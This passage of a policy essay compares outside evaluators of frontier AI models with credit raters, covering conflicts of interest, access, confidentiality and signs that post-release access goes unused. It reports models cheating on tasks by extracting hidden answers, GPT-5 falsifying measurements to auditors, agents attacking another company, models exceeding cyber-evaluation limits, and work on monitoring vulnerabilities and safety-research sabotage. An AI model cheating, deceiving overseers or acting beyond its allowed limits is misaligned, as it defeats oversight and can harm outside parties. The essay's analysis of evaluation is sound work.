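Brundage and colleagues rely more on financial auditing. Before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Apollo could face a milder conflict of interest if it evaluated a developer that also bought its monitoring software. Apollo says its product team is separate from its research, but both belong to the same company.

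METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so its expected lost fees in Rater B's calculation would be zero. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies (METR's *Why donate?*). But it could still lose free tokens and, more importantly, access to the next model.

The best evidence of this pressure is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR disclosed that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the project. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

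METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator with no commercial ties might also have dropped a weak claim. But ratings are useful largely because they let investors compare securities, and METR avoided that kind of comparison.

A legal right to access would reduce this dependence but not end it, because a developer that dislikes a report can still choose another evaluator for its next pre-release test. The Code's safety chapter covers only about 5 to 15 companies, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them has few others to study.

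The small number of companies also makes uninvited work more rewarding. A rating on one of 1,480 structured deals a year might attract little attention, but a serious flaw in a leading AI model would be news. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators choose projects partly by how risky a system is and how much they expect to learn from it. Both criteria would favor the models covered by the Code.

Evaluators also have less reason than raters to fear retaliation from each other. Neither METR nor a government institute has paying clients among the developers. In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on standards. Dave and colleagues say that evaluators have since proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering model access, recusal and pay that depends on the result.

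A shortage of staff may limit evaluators more than rivalry does. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organizations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. METR's founder explains that it wants people who might otherwise work at AI companies (Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), so it has to compete for them. With so few specialists available, an evaluator might reasonably accept one company's invitation and not use its right to more limited access at another.

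### Who acts on the results?

According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Arrangers also changed their deals after talking to raters, but often to get a better rating with the smallest possible cushion against losses. A developer could likewise adjust a model to pass a known test without making it much safer, which is one reason evaluators keep some of their methods private.

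Governments are another audience for AI evaluations. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help, and METR's president and Apollo's chief executive both gave evidence to the US Senate in September 2026. Callahan reported on the news site Forkast that the US government had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 under a voluntary pre-release testing framework. If so, officials may have a use for test results, but this does not show that they would act on an unsolicited evaluation.

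Insurers seem likely customers for AI evaluations because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but so far some have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, but they acknowledge little evidence on alternatives to payment by the developer and recommend no payment model. No insurer or investor is known to have changed its terms because of an uninvited evaluation.

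Weak demand stopped raters from publishing because readers were their most likely source of income. AI evaluators funded by donors can publish even when demand is weak, but their results could still have little effect. Investors knew of Fitch's objections to the Credit Suisse mortgage deal, for example, and still showed good interest in it.

But a new AI evaluator with a convincing test can get customers' attention more easily than a new rater could, because AI customers generally have no list of approved evaluators like the lists of raters in many investors' guidelines. If regulators or insurers draw up such a list, established evaluators could gain paying customers, but newcomers could lose this advantage.

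### What the access would let them see

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives an idea of how useful the Code's post-release access might be. METR (2026) received a version of the model with its guardrails removed and access to its raw chain of thought. Under the Code, uninvited evaluators are promised much the same material once a model is on the market.

METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

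| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. But access to the model alone was enough for it to detect more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

METR could not establish whether future models that appeared better behaved had merely learned to avoid detection. It wrote that this would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, because these problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

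Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in more extensive testing, but METR's experience supports Apollo's argument. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said that studying the companies' internal models and practices had let it set limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also found assessing a whole company at regular intervals more promising than testing one model at release.

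This could leave the access unused, though for a different reason than in structured finance. The loan tape and legal documents contained most of what Rater B needed, but it had no reason to spend money studying them. METR has a reason to do the work but may not get the right material under the Code. Evaluators with narrower questions, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack once its safeguards are removed, would probably find the access more useful.

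Lack of time is less of a problem after release. Brundage and colleagues say that pre-release tests rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days. An uninvited evaluator under the Code has no launch date to meet. Raters also had no deadline after a sale and did not use the extra time, but AI evaluators regularly study models that are already public.

Confidentiality has restricted evaluators much as it restricted raters. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In June 2026, METR still needed OpenAI's review and approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation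 as "robust formal oversight".

METR obtained better terms for the Frontier Risk Report. The companies had no right to approve the report, although they could remove their own non-public information from it. If developers follow the Code, it would go further by letting an uninvited evaluator publish after a limited delay.

Developers have legitimate security reasons for caution. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. METR also reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce these risks with precautions such as the six-level confidentiality system described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A small university team may not be able to afford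 such precautions, and a developer could cite them when refusing the team access.

### Mostly invited guests

Evaluators have published unwelcome findings about models they were invited to test. Apollo reported that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors in Apollo's tests, although it deceived less often than an earlier OpenAI model (Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*). METR tested the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both. The raters published far fewer unwelcome findings, since they released some commentary but almost no unsolicited ratings.

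A company that invites an evaluator presumably expects an acceptable result. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent, according to Brundage and colleagues. Many of the published results therefore come from companies that were willing to be tested, and nobody knows how evaluators would fare at the others.

The terms of an invitation can also hide bad results. METR let companies leave its risk project silently before they approved any disclosures. The final report covers four companies, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left. Arrangers similarly escaped bad results by dropping a strict rater before the sale.

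In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct rivals, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards disabled, and released the findings at the same time (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). This shows that competitors can criticize each other in public, which Moody's and S&P seldom did through ratings. But both companies had agreed to the exercise in advance, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one of them objected.

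Government evaluators also work partly by agreement with developers. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that AISI developed in its wider work on the risk of losing control of AI, and mentions a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. AISI is publicly funded, so it does not need Anthropic's money, but it still has to get access to a model to test.

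### Signs that the access is going unused

For the Code's post-release access, the figures to watch would be applications, admissions and published evaluations. Different patterns would have different causes:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Few evaluators apply | They lack funding or don't find the access useful | The Rule 17g-5 program |
| Many apply but developers admit few | The developers' criteria are too strict | Social media platforms that obstructed researchers |
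| Developers admit many but few publish | Evaluators find little to report or fear losing future invitations | Morningstar, which used arrangers' files mainly for a subscriber service |
| Evaluators publish, but only about companies that already invite them | The right adds little to what goodwill provides | Fitch's comments on deals it had first seen at the arranger's request |

The last pattern would be easy to miss because the total number of evaluations could look adequate. Uninvited studies of models from xAI and Mistral would be the most informative. Both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter but have been less consistent about inviting evaluators. Meta had not signed as of January 2026, so studies of its models would not provide the same test.

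Developers don't have to report these admissions to the AI Office, so evaluators could keep their own count of admissions and refusals, perhaps through the AI Evaluator Forum.

Published evaluations should also disclose who paid, who could edit the text and what the evaluator had agreed to keep secret. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist that covers auditors' pay, non-disclosure agreements and reviewers. These details would help readers judge whether an evaluator that agreed with the developer had been free to disagree.

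Disagreements are the sign most relevant to the SEC's original aim of exposing inflated ratings, but a small sample may not contain any. Suppose one in ten of the developers' safety claims is wrong, and evaluators test one randomly chosen claim per evaluation and catch every error. Five evaluations would then have a 59% chance of producing no disagreements, so a first year without any would mean little. With 30 evaluations the chance falls to about 4%, and continued agreement would suggest that developers' claims were more reliable than assumed, or that evaluators were missing errors or not reporting them.
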